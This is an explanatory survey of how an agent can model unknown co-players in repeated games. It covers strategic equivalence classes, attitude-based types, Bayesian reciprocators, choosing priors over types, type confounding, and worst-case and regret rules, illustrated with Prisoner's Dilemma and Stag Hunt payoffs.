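An agent can use the vector in place of a type, and plan with the predictor as HBA plans with a program. Unlike a list of types, the vectors can represent a new co-player as falling between familiar ones, and they may capture habits that nobody has named. But the individual numbers needn't correspond to anything a designer would recognise, such as generosity or planning depth, and the predictions may be poor for co-players unlike those in the training data.

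The vector also depends on the recorded agents' partners. If those partners cooperated in every round, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat would leave identical records, so no encoder could distinguish them. A designer who wants different vectors for the two has to include partners who sometimes defect.

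## When two agents count as the same type

Whether Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat need different descriptions depends on what the designer will use the descriptions for. There are at least four criteria for counting two co-players as the same type:

- they have the same preferences and beliefs, as in Harsanyi's definition;
- they behave the same way after every history, so they are the same policy type;
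- the agent has the same best responses to both;
- the agent has the same best responses to both and earns the same by playing them.

Each strategy the agent might play earns the same payoff against two co-players with the same policy, so its best responses to them are also the same. But co-players with different policies can also share a best response. Always Cooperate and Always Defect never take the same action, yet a designer choosing between Always Defect and Tit for Tat for the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma should pick Always Defect against either.

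Preferences and beliefs have no clear place in this order. Two players with the same preferences and beliefs can behave differently because they follow different equilibria, and two players with different preferences can behave the same way.

### Classes based on best responses

A driver needs to know which side of the road other drivers use, but not whether their cars are automatic. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, turned this distinction into a definition. If BR(π) is the set of all the agent's best responses to a co-player policy π, then π and π′ are *strategically equivalent* when

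BR(π) = BR(π′).

All policies that are equivalent to each other form a *strategic equivalence class*. A finer relation, called *valued*, also requires each best response to earn the same against π as against π′.

Suppose the agent knows only that the co-player's policy belongs to a certain set. The set is *strategically unambiguous* if the agent has the same best responses to every policy in it. It contains no irrelevant information if adding any other policy would make it ambiguous. Lauffer and colleagues proved that the sets with both properties are exactly the strategic equivalence classes. If a policy outside an unambiguous set had the same best responses as the policies inside it, adding it would not make the set ambiguous. So a set with both properties must already contain every policy with those best responses, which makes it a whole class. These classes are the largest sets from which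 the agent can still determine exactly which of its own policies are optimal.

In an example from the paper, player X chooses A or B and player Y chooses C, D or E. Both get 1 point if the choices are A and C, A and E, or B and D, and nothing otherwise. Y can randomise in infinitely many ways, but these fall into only three classes, according to X's best choice. X should choose A if Y chooses D less than half the time, and B if Y chooses D more than half the time. If Y chooses D exactly half the time, A and B are equally good.

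The theorem preserves every optimal policy, which is slightly more than most designers need, because one would be enough. X could put a player who chooses D exactly half the time in either of the other classes without losing anything, but then there would be more than one correct way to divide the policies.

### Computing the classes

For a game with one round, we can list the co-player's policies, find the best responses to each, and group the policies with the same best responses. This is hopeless for long games, so Lauffer and colleagues work backwards from the last round, using the valued relation. After a given history, two co-player policies are in the same class if they meet two conditions:

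1. The same immediate actions are best for the agent against both, and lead to the same expected payoff from then on.
2. After any of those actions, and anything the agent might then observe, the two policies are in the same class in the next round.

The algorithm has already found the next round's classes, so it can look up whether the second condition holds. It also needs to consider only one policy from each later class. This saves a lot of computation. In one test, an older method for finding best responses failed to finish within 30 minutes once the game had more than two steps.

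There can still be many classes if the co-player randomises. Suppose an agent and its co-player each choose one of ten actions and score a point if they match. The co-player may choose with equal probability from any group of the actions, and the agent's best responses are then the actions in that group. Each group gives a different class, so there are 1,023 classes, compared with ten if the co-player never randomises.

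Lauffer and colleagues applied their method to small versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. In one kitchen, the cooks had seven time steps to put a tomato into a pot and add an onion exactly one step later. There were two classes, depending on which cook took which vegetable. In a second kitchen, both cooks needed the same central square, and the two classes differed in who used it first. In a third, the cooks walked around an island and could choose among several routes and pots, but there was only one class. The agent could watch where the other cook went and adapt, so Lauffer and colleagues concluded that it didn't need to know anything about the other cook beforehand.

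This conclusion depends on which co-players are allowed. For the last two kitchens, the paper includes only policies from equilibria in which each cook would keep choosing optimally even after a mistake. That excludes a cook who deliberately blocks the way, so the agent still needs to know that the other cook is competent and wants the meal to succeed.

When the pot in the first kitchen blocked the cooks' view of each other, the number of classes rose from two to six. The agent now had to know who would take which vegetable and at which of three times the tomato would go in. Lauffer and colleagues infer that knowledge about a co-player matters in Overcooked when both cooks must commit at the same time to plans that may be incompatible. They suggest this is why agents trained without human data can cooperate fairly well with people in the game. Their definitions also cover games with conflicting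 interests, but they computed classes only for games where both players receive the same payoff.

### The same co-players in two games

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves conflicting interests, but with only two candidate policies, Always Defect and Tit for Tat, we can find the classes of opponents by hand. Over ten rounds, Always Defect earns 10 points more than Tit for Tat against Always Cooperate and 1 point more against Always Defect, but 17 points less against Tit for Tat. Always Cooperate and Always Defect therefore form one class, because Always Defect is the better policy against both, and Tit for Tat is alone in another.

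Now let the same players meet for ten rounds of the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the better reply to cooperation.

| Agent's policy | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 30 | 20 | 21 |
| Tit for Tat | 40 | 18 | 40 |

In the Stag Hunt, Tit for Tat is the better reply to both Always Cooperate and itself, so those two co-players belong together and Always Defect is alone. The grouping has changed even though the co-players have not. A designer who learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma to treat Always Cooperate like Always Defect, and did the same in the Stag Hunt, would lose 10 points against every unconditional cooperator. A taxonomy that works for both games has to separate any two co-players that have different best replies in either game, which here means separating all three.

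The classes still depend on the game under the valued relation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Always Defect earns 40 points against Always Cooperate but 10 against another defector, so the valued relation puts all three co-players in different classes. In the Stag Hunt, Tit for Tat earns 40 against both Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat, so those two co-players stay in the same class.

The valued relation does help if the agent might be able to refuse to play. Suppose it can take 20 points instead of playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. It should play against Always Cooperate and refuse against Always Defect, although if it had to play, Always Defect would be the better policy against both. The agent should make the same decision for all co-players in the same valued class, whatever it can get by refusing.

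The classes also work only if the agent knows which class it faces. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its co-player in the Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to the class containing Always Cooperate and Always Defect, and a 20% chance that it is Tit for Tat. If the whole 80% is Always Cooperate, defecting throughout is ahead by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 17 = 4.6 points on average. If the whole 80% is Always Defect, defecting throughout is behind by 2.6. The agent therefore has to know how the 80% divides between the two co-players. The valued relation isn't always enough either. It groups Always Cooperate with Tit for Tat in the Stag Hunt, but an agent that chooses Always Defect by mistake loses 10 points against one and 19 against the other. For a grouping to be safe whatever the probabilities, the difference in payoff between any two of the agent's policies must be the same against every member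 of a group.

### More games, more classes

The unforgiving Grim behaves like Tit for Tat against both of the agent's candidate strategies. Tit for Tat never gives Grim a reason to defect, and Always Defect immediately provokes both Grim and Tit for Tat. So Grim and Tit for Tat share a class in both games. They belong to different classes in a third game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent must defect in round one, perhaps because it is still carrying out an old order.

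| Agent's policy after round one | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat | Against Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Tit for Tat | 31 | 10 | 20 | 12 |

Two Tit for Tat players now take turns exploiting each other, which still earns the agent more than Always Defect would. Grim defects forever after the first defection, so Always Defect scores 1 point more against it. Always Defect also scores more against Always Cooperate, and the two candidates tie against a defector.

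| Setting | Classes |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always Cooperate and Always Defect; Tit for Tat and Grim |
| Stag Hunt | Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim; Always Defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a forced first defection | Always Cooperate and Grim; Always Defect; Tit for Tat |

A taxonomy for all three games has to separate all four co-players.

This splitting can continue until every class contains just one pattern of behaviour. A game can separate any two policies that never randomise but would respond differently to some sequence of the agent's moves. It gives the agent 1 point for making the shortest such sequence of moves and then matching the co-player's next action, and nothing otherwise. After those moves, the agent does best by cooperating against one policy and defecting against the other, so the two policies fall into different classes. In a game of two rounds, a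 co-player's behaviour consists of a first action and a reply to each of the agent's two possible first actions, which gives 8 patterns. Three rounds give 128 patterns, and ten give 2 to the power of 1,023. A taxonomy that had to work for every possible game would need a separate class for each pattern.

Whether two co-players count as the same type also depends on which policies the agent can use. If the designer could choose any policy, Always Cooperate and Always Defect would no longer have the same best responses in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, a policy that defects until the co-player defects and then cooperates is optimal against Always Cooperate but not against Always Defect. A class is therefore useful only for a stated range of games and a stated set of agent policies.

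### Attitudes towards the co-player's payoff

Someone who wants a taxonomy for many games can object to this definition, because best responses change with the game and "cooperate" may have no clear meaning in the next one. They would instead define a type by attributes that a player keeps from game to game, such as how much it cares about others. The player's behaviour in a new game would then follow from those attributes and the new payoffs.

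Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, tested one such attribute at the University of Minnesota. They gave each simulated player an *attitude*, a number *a*, and had it act as if its payoff were

own payoff + *a* × co-player's payoff.

A player with an attitude of 0 is indifferent to the co-player's payoff, one with an attitude of 1 values both players' payoffs equally, and one with an attitude of −1 cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

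Two players met 1,000 times, each time in a new game with 16 moves per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. They can't use Tit for Tat because nothing identifies a move as cooperation or defection. Instead, a player adjusts the payoffs using both players' attitudes, finds a Nash equilibrium of the adjusted game, and plays its part in that equilibrium.

This approach produces cooperation when the players know each other's attitudes. *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) reports that two indifferent players earned 0.80 per game on average, two with an attitude of 0.2 earned 0.87, and two with an attitude of 1 earned 0.90. The effect in any particular game could be quite different from the average. It was irregular in games with only two moves per player, since one move may be dominant whatever a player's attitude.

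When attitudes are private, the agent has to infer them from the co-player's moves. Damer and Gini's agent kept 200 guesses, each combining the co-player's attitude, the co-player's belief about the agent's attitude, and the co-player's method of choosing between equilibria. After each game, the agent kept mainly the guesses that had made the observed move likely, and varied them slightly. This reliably identified the attitude and the belief. The agent then adopted an attitude 0.1 higher than its estimate of the co-player's, so that two such agents would gradually become more generous towards each other. Their later paper, *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, found that a few games were enough to reach cooperation, even with co-players that change over time.

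The 2008 simulations show that an agent can discover a co-player's attitude even when the game keeps changing, but the co-players chose their moves using the formula. The simulations don't show that agents built in other ways have anything like a stable attitude.

Attitudes also weren't enough to predict moves. The random games typically had about eight equilibria each, and when each player picked one at random, cooperation became impossible even though they knew each other's attitudes. If each player wrongly assumed that the other was indifferent, neither gained from the other's generosity. They couldn't solve this by announcing their attitudes, because an indifferent player earns more by claiming to be generous.

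### One attitude in two games

To see what a player's attitude doesn't settle, we can apply it to a single round of each of the earlier games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the co-player 3, whatever the co-player does. A player with attitude *a* therefore cooperates if 3*a* is greater than 1, or *a* is greater than 1/3. The attitude determines the action, but we learn little about the attitude from seeing the action, because players with attitudes of 0.4 and 1 both cooperate, and players with attitudes of 0.3 and −1 both defect. Damer and Gini noticed the same problem in a version where a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 points. They give a threshold of 0.66 for cooperating, so a quite generous player with an attitude of 0.5 may look just like a hostile one.

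In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation compares 4 + 4*a* for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and cooperates if *a* is greater than −1/4. A player who expects defection compares 3*a* with 2 + 2*a*, and cooperates only if *a* is greater than 2. A player with an attitude between −1/4 and 2 will do whatever they expect the co-player to do. This range includes indifferent players and players who value the co-player's points as highly as their own. A designer who knew a co-player's attitude exactly could therefore predict what it will do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but usually not in the Stag Hunt.

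### An agent that asks whether others are like itself

A fixed attitude also can't represent someone who is generous only to people who would be generous in return. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent of this kind, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe.) Its utility is

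Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to *j* having the same kind of utility function as itself. They compared it with Selfish players, who value only their own payoffs, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's equally.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to lose 1 point to give the other 3. A Reciprocator gives if it thinks the probability that the other is also a Reciprocator is above 1/3. Bob is a Reciprocator who starts with probabilities of 0.5 for Reciprocator and 0.25 each for Selfish and Altruistic. If nobody makes mistakes and Alice gives on the first turn, he rules out Selfish, and his probability that she is a Reciprocator rises to 2/3. If she keeps her point, he concludes that she is Selfish and stops giving.

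The same action can mean something different later. If Bob has just refused to give, Alice may refuse because she is a Reciprocator who now distrusts him. To interpret her choice, Bob has to know what she believes about him, which could restart the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by having players use what they have both observed, and assuming these observations are common knowledge. Bob can then calculate what anyone who had seen only those events would believe, and treat this as Alice's belief.

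The main tests used a program that generated a new decision each time. One player chose between doing nothing and various transfers to one or two others, with random costs and benefits. In simulated populations of ten players, where successful types tended to spread by imitation, Selfish players were the most common type when each pair faced fewer than three decisions together, and Reciprocators were the most common when each pair faced three or more. With nine decisions per pair, Reciprocators remained ahead of Selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes. Reciprocators also did well when players never met twice but could see how others had behaved, but they lost this advantage when players misperceived at least 7.5% of actions.

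Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then put the same agent, the Reciprocator, into the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with well-known policies, including Tit for Tat; Win-Stay, Lose-Shift; and a policy that defects for one round after being exploited and then forgives. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative policy depended on whether players moved simultaneously or in turn. When the Reciprocator was included, it was the most common type in both versions under most conditions. This supports defining types by utility functions, since one type defined this way worked in many settings where a fixed policy would have had to change or could not have been used at all.

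But the Reciprocator's prior included every type in the competition, so it always had a grain of truth, an advantage that a designer facing strangers lacks. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found similar results when they varied the Reciprocator's initial probability of 0.5 for its own type, but this doesn't test how it would perform against a type missing from its prior.

The Reciprocator also defines sameness narrowly: another player does not count as the same type just by being generous. Once the Reciprocator is sure that another player is Altruistic, it gives that player's payoff no weight and acts selfishly towards it.

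The tests mostly avoided the difficulty with attitudes in the Stag Hunt, because only one player acted at a time in the randomly created decisions, so nobody had to guess what another player would do. In the Stag Hunt, the Reciprocator's weight on the co-player's payoff is always between 0 and 1, and at any weight in that range, its best action depends on what it expects the co-player to do. Even if two Reciprocators are certain of each other's type, one that expects the other to defect gets a utility of 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. They can therefore keep defecting although each would prefer that both cooperate.

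A designer who defines types by utility functions still needs to specify what the co-player expects, how it chooses between equilibria and how far ahead it plans. These may change with the game even if the co-player's concern for others does not. That concern stays constant in the simulated Reciprocators because their programmers fixed it, but people may weigh others' payoffs differently when they bargain than when they share, and only experiments can show whether they do.

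## Expected payoff under a distribution of types

However a designer defines types, the agent needs a policy before anyone knows which type it will meet. The standard rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. If P(θ) is the probability of meeting type θ, and U(π, θ) is what the agent earns with policy π against that type, the designer picks the π that maximises

Σ P(θ) · U(π, θ),

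where the sum runs over all the types. The rule also covers agents that update their beliefs during play, because starting from a prior, updating it and responding is itself one complete policy.

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the opponent is equally likely to play Always Cooperate, Always Defect or Tit for Tat. An agent that plays Tit for Tat earns (30 + 9 + 30)/3 = 23 points on average, and one that always defects earns (40 + 10 + 13)/3 = 21. The designer should choose Tit for Tat.

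### What counts as one type

Now suppose the designer lists programs instead of policies, and three of the five programs always cooperate. One contains only the instruction to cooperate, another retaliates only if someone switches on an option that nobody uses, and the third has a bug that keeps it from retaliating. If each program has probability 1/5, Always Defect averages 28.6 points and Tit for Tat 25.8. The designer should now choose Always Defect, although the co-players' possible behaviours are the same as before.

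To see when the answer changes, let p_C, p_D and p_T be the probabilities of Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Weighting the payoff differences between the two policies by these probabilities, we find that Tit for Tat is the better choice when

17 p_T > 10 p_C + p_D.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as p_T > p_C/2 + 1/18. If every entry on the list has the same weight and Always Cooperate appears *k* times, the condition becomes 17 > 10*k* + 1. This holds for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2, so a single duplicate reverses the decision.

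The designer could also give equal weight to the two classes based on best responses. One class contains Always Cooperate and Always Defect, and the other contains only Tit for Tat. The table is calculated with the larger class's probability split evenly between its two members.

| What gets equal weight | p_C | p_D | p_T | Always Defect earns | Tit for Tat earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three policies | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 21 | 23 |
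| Five programs | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 28.6 | 25.8 |
| Two classes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 19 | 24.75 |

"Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the designer has decided what counts as one type. Duplicates do no harm if they and the original split the probability the original would have had alone. The five-program weights would be right if the agent will meet each program equally often. The mistake is to set weights by counting the programs on a list without knowing how common each one is.

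Parameters cause the same problem. Suppose the designer knows only that a Generous Tit for Tat player forgives a defection with a probability *g* between 0.1 and 1. If all values of *g* are equally likely, there is a 56% chance that *g* is above 0.5. But the designer could also describe the player by 1/*g*, the average number of defections until one is forgiven, which lies between 1 and 10. If all values of 1/*g* are equally likely, the chance that *g* is above 0.5 is only 11%.

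An agent that learns during play depends less on the weights. The plan that defects once and then cooperates if the co-player cooperated has a higher expected payoff than either Always Defect or Tit for Tat, with both the three-entry and the five-entry lists. It scores 31.2 points with the five-entry list. But neither list includes Grim, which responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

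### Probabilities from experts and records

A designer can ask an expert how common each type is, but the expert's types may be too coarse. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction. An expert might expect other drivers either to give way or to go first, but a driver can give way at many different distances. Recorded traffic would show those distances but may contain few rare events such as emergency braking.

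Records also have to be large when two policies have similar expected payoffs. Suppose 100 earlier co-players included 45 Always Cooperate, 25 Always Defect and 30 Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat is ahead by an average of 0.35 points per game. But the difference between the two policies in a single game ranges from −10 to 17, so this average has a standard error of about 1.15 points, and the records don't show which policy is better. If the true difference is as small as the estimate, though, choosing the worse policy loses only about 0.35 points per game.

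More records won't help if they leave out what the designer needs to know. If the earlier agents cooperated in every round, the designer would learn only that Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat together make up 75% of co-players. Tit for Tat is the better choice if at least 29% of all co-players play it, but the records are consistent with any share from 0% to 75%.

Records can also mislead a designer about a type whose members differ. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. The table gives the share of patients who recovered.

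| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for both groups but worse overall, because most of the patients who received it had large stones, which are harder to treat. An agent that groups all kidney stone patients into one type and learns from the totals will choose the worse treatment for everyone. Xing and colleagues call this *type confounding*. If both treatments had the same mix of patients as the whole study, the overall success rates would be 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed.

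Grouping co-players by best response doesn't prevent this. Suppose cooperators avoided agents known to defect. In games against the class that contains Always Cooperate and Always Defect, Always Defect players met a cooperator 10% of the time, while Tit for Tat players met one 90% of the time. In the records, Always Defect then averages 13 points and Tit for Tat 27.9, although Always Defect is the better policy against each member of the class.

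Xing and colleagues correct for type confounding by giving less weight to individuals who are overrepresented in the records of a particular policy. They tested the method in a game where two predators have to catch the same prey. One policy was best with every teammate, but the training data favoured another. Four existing methods often chose the wrong policy. Watching the teammate for longer raised most methods' rate of correct choices by about 10 percentage points, but they were still about 40 points behind the corrected method. The correction requires knowing which individual produced each record, and it assumes that nothing else influenced both the choice of policy and the result.

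### Populations with their own conventions

Even a designer with accurate probabilities for each type may not know how to behave towards a population that has its own conventions. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) considers an AI assistant that joins a hospital's surgeons. Each surgeon's type is a private payoff function, which may depend on experience. Two surgeons who have never worked together might both start cautiously. If one then speeds up and the other doesn't, each learns how experienced the other is.

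Bandyopadhyay and colleagues ask whether we could assume that the surgeons are sensible instead of observing them. They assume that each member of the population does nearly as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight, whoever the partner is. They also assume that any two members do about as well together as they would in an equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for both. These assumptions aren't enough, because members can use an arbitrary signal to recognise each other and cooperate less with anyone who gets it wrong.

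The data needed to learn the signal from records can grow exponentially with the signal's length. In one construction, where members only have to do well with each other, each member makes a sequence of moves and its partner has to give the matching reply. With ten possible moves, there are a million sequences of six, and a newcomer can only guess the reply to a sequence that isn't in the records.

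If members also respond sensibly to any partner, the newcomer can imitate them for a few rounds, choose a strategy based on what happened, and then stick to it while the partner learns to respond well. The newcomer needs only enough records to imitate the opening, not the whole interaction. With two actions per player, there are 1,024 possible histories after five rounds and more than 10 to the power of 60 after a hundred.

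These results measure success by the partner's payoff, so they suit an assistant better than an agent that pursues its own payoff. They also show that even unlimited records may not be enough if the population satisfies only the first assumption. Suppose each partner's payoff depends only on the agent's action, and half the partners want A while the other half want B. Partners have no reason to act in a way that reveals their preference, so the agent may be unable to do better than guess.

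### Probabilities from calculation

Without records, a designer can try to calculate which co-players would remain if successful policies spread. Suppose each policy's share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its average score. If the three policies start with equal shares, Always Defect dies out, leaving about 27% Always Cooperate and 73% Tit for Tat. If the population starts with 95% Always Defect and 5% Tit for Tat, only Always Defect survives. Equilibrium analysis doesn't settle which population to expect either, so with both methods the designer needs additional information about the population's history.

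*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) instead examines which priors lead to good results, whether or not they are accurate. It compares ten automatic methods for setting priors. The *utility prior* makes each type's probability proportional to the tenth power of what the agent would earn by responding optimally to that type. The *Stackelberg prior* uses what the co-player would earn instead.

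In the running example, the agent's better policy earns 40 points against Always Cooperate, 10 against Always Defect and 30 against Tit for Tat. The utility prior therefore gives Always Cooperate a probability of about 95%, Tit for Tat about 5% and Always Defect about one in a million. When the agent plays its better policy, Always Cooperate earns 0, Always Defect 10 and Tit for Tat 30, so the Stackelberg prior gives Tit for Tat almost all of the probability. A designer choosing between the two fixed policies would pick Always Defect under the utility prior and Tit for Tat under the Stackelberg prior.

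Albrecht and colleagues tested the priors in 78 repeated games with two actions per player, where each player ranked the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Their agent used the HBA algorithm with ten types, always including the true one. Its co-player was either a randomly generated type or one of two learning algorithms that respond to how often the agent has taken each action.

The agent often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds and usually in fewer than 20, yet the prior could still affect its payoffs thousands of rounds later. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves, which change how the co-player adapts. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because the agent could see how to steer the game back. At other times it increased it, because some differences between types appear only further ahead.

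The utility prior consistently raised the agent's own payoffs compared with equal weights. The Stackelberg prior consistently raised the co-player's payoffs and the total. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so concentrating probability on fewer types doesn't explain the effects of the other two priors. The differences were modest. In each of three examples the paper plots, the average payoffs under all ten priors lie within 0.2 points of each other.

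Albrecht and colleagues suggest that designers might no longer have to choose priors by hand. They say the utility prior resembles optimism, because the agent acts as if it had met a profitable co-player and corrects itself if it hasn't. This approach worked in an experiment where the true type was always among those the agent considered and the agent could change its policy quickly. A designer who has to commit to a fixed policy can't rely on later corrections, and neither can an agent whose first mistake provokes a player like Grim.

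### When the design changes the distribution

The expected-payoff rule treats the probabilities as fixed, but they may depend on the policy the designer chooses. The designer should then maximise

Σ P(θ | π) · U(π, θ),

where P(θ | π) is the probability of meeting type θ if the agent uses policy π.

For example, a designer who expects the agent to meet the five programs equally often will choose Always Defect, which averages 28.6 points. But if the three cooperative programs can look up the agent's record and refuse to play with it, the agent will meet only Always Defect and Tit for Tat, and average 11.5. All five programs would still play with an agent that plays Tit for Tat, and it would average 25.8.

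Co-players can also adapt. A program that always cooperates scores 0 against the defecting agent, so its owner has a reason to replace it. If all three owners switch to Tit for Tat, the defecting agent's average falls to 12.4. A Tit for Tat agent would still average 25.8, because it scores 30 against both Tit for Tat and programs that always cooperate.

This feedback affects how a designer should interpret past records. In the example of type confounding, Always Defect averaged 13 points and Tit for Tat 27.9 because cooperators avoided defectors. If cooperators will avoid the new agent too when it defects, those averages are correct forecasts, and the adjustment Xing and colleagues propose would make them less accurate. The adjustment is appropriate if the difference in co-players had another cause, such as an organiser pairing defecting agents with each other.

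*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) extends the feedback by treating the designers as players too. Each designer's move is the agent it deploys, and the designers are in equilibrium if none would gain by deploying a different one. This game between designers can again have multiple equilibria. Two teams could each train agents that treat each other fairly, but one team's agents could still do badly with the other's because the teams settled on different equilibria.

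### Designers with incompatible priors

Designers who follow the expected-payoff rule can still reach a bad outcome if their priors differ. Suppose one designer gives equal weight to the three policies and builds an agent that plays Tit for Tat. Another gives equal weight to the five programs and builds an agent that always defects. When the two agents meet, the first earns 9 points and the second earns 13. If both designers had used the first prior, their agents would have earned 30 each.

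Clifton shows that differing priors can also cause threats to be carried out. Suppose one agent demands resources from another and threatens to harm it if it refuses. The target would lose 10 points by giving in and 40 if the threat were carried out. It doesn't know whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. It gives in if it thinks the probability that the threatener has done so is above 1/4, because it would then lose more than 10 points on average by refusing.

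A threatener that can bind itself will do so only if it expects the target to give in. If both agents know what probability the target assigns, either the target gives in or the threatener doesn't bind itself, so no threat is carried out. But suppose the target thinks the probability is 0.1, and the threatener believes the target thinks it is 0.5. The threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

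Game theorists usually avoid this case by assuming a common prior. Clifton argues that AI agents built by different developers won't have one unless the developers coordinate. The developers could build a single agent together or agree on a complete set of designs. They could also agree only on how their agents should arrive at a shared probability when the stakes are high, for instance by choosing the one that best fits the data both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' stated probabilities wouldn't work, because the target would gain by claiming to think the threat was empty. All these solutions require developers to communicate in advance, so they don't help a designer whose agent will meet strangers.

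### Worst cases and regrets

A designer who doesn't trust any distribution can use a rule that needs only a list of possible co-players. The *worst-case* rule, or maximin, is to choose the policy whose lowest payoff is highest. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the policy's payoff against a co-player and the best payoff any candidate policy gets against that co-player.

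| Agent's policy | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 10 (against Always Defect) | 17 (against Tit for Tat) |
| Tit for Tat | 9 (against Always Defect) | 10 (against Always Cooperate) |

The worst-case rule picks Always Defect, and minimax regret picks Tit for Tat. Listing Always Cooperate three times doesn't change either choice, because repeating a column doesn't change any strategy's lowest payoff or largest regret.

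Both rules ignore anything the designer knows about how likely each type is. If 99% of co-players play Tit for Tat and 1% always defect, the worst-case rule still picks Always Defect, and the agent averages about 13 points when it could have averaged almost 30. If 99% of co-players always cooperate, minimax regret still picks Tit for Tat, which gives up almost 10 points per game.

The designer can reduce the largest regret by letting the agent choose its policy at random. If the agent plays Always Defect with probability 10/27 and Tit for Tat otherwise, its average regret is about 6.3 points against both Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat, and less against Always Defect. It can still lose 17 points in a single game by picking the wrong policy.

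Albrecht and colleagues used this calculation for four of the priors they tested. The probabilities minimise the largest expected loss for an agent that draws one type at random and plans against it. For the two policies here, Tit for Tat would get a probability of 17/27. But an agent that averages over this prior, as HBA does, would always play Tit for Tat and lose 10 points against Always Cooperate. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may therefore not hold.

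Both rules also depend on which policies are listed. The plan that tests the co-player by defecting once has a largest regret of 1 point against the three listed policies. If the designer adds Grim, this rises to 20, and Tit for Tat is again the best of the three candidates.

### Worst cases within each type

A compromise is to consider the worst case within each type but average across types. The designer might be able to estimate how many co-players are "nice", in Axelrod's sense of never defecting first, but not how many of those are Always Cooperate and how many are Tit for Tat. Always Defect earns at least 13 points against a nice player, and Tit for Tat earns 30 against either kind. If *w* is the probability that a co-player is nice and all others always defect, the comparison is between

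13*w* + 10(1 − *w*) for Always Defect and 30*w* + 9(1 − *w*) for Tit for Tat.

Tit for Tat is the better choice if *w* is above 1/18. The designer no longer needs to know how many of the nice players are of each type, but loses points if most of them always cooperate. With 90% Always Cooperate and 5% each of the other two types, the designer would choose Tit for Tat under this rule, although Always Defect would earn 8.2 points more on average.

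Bernhard and Knoll apply this idea to driving. An expert specifies the range of physically possible behaviour, such as every gap another driver might want to leave at a junction. The designer divides this range into equal parts and treats each part as a type. During the drive, the planner updates the probability of each type and assumes that a driver of that type will do whatever is worst for the agent within that part of the range. Using a single part gives the worst-case rule, and the planner becomes less cautious as the number of parts increases.

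In one simulation, an agent had to cross a point that eight others were also trying to cross. With 16 parts, the planner had no collisions and reached its goal more often than a planner that averaged within each part. When the others' preferred gaps were spread evenly around zero, the 16-part planner did as well as a planner given their true behaviour. The pure worst-case planner was so cautious that it usually ran out of time. Using more than 16 parts made results worse, possibly because the agent's beliefs about the parts became unstable.

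In a simulated lane change, Bernhard and Knoll's planner was only slightly better than the one that averaged. The other drivers varied in five ways, but types based only on preferred speed gave the best success rate, and adding a second parameter didn't help. In both simulations, the other drivers followed the same formula that the planner used to predict them. The results therefore show that the method can handle unknown parameters, but not that it would work if the formula were wrong.

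### Rules that don't depend on players' beliefs

Someone who sets the rules of the game, instead of designing one player, can sometimes make the players' beliefs about each other irrelevant. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied when this is possible in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). Suppose a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each has a reason to misstate what the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on the price they expect the other to name. If the rule-setter instead fixes a price of 50 and asks each whether they want to trade, both should answer honestly whatever they believe about each other.

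Bergemann and Morris considered goals that specify one outcome for every combination of preferences. They showed that rules can achieve such a goal for all possible beliefs only if some rules exist under which each player would still want to report honestly after learning everyone else's preferences, as long as the others are honest too. Such rules work even if the designer is mistaken about the players' beliefs about each other, including the higher-order beliefs that caused trouble in the e-mail game.

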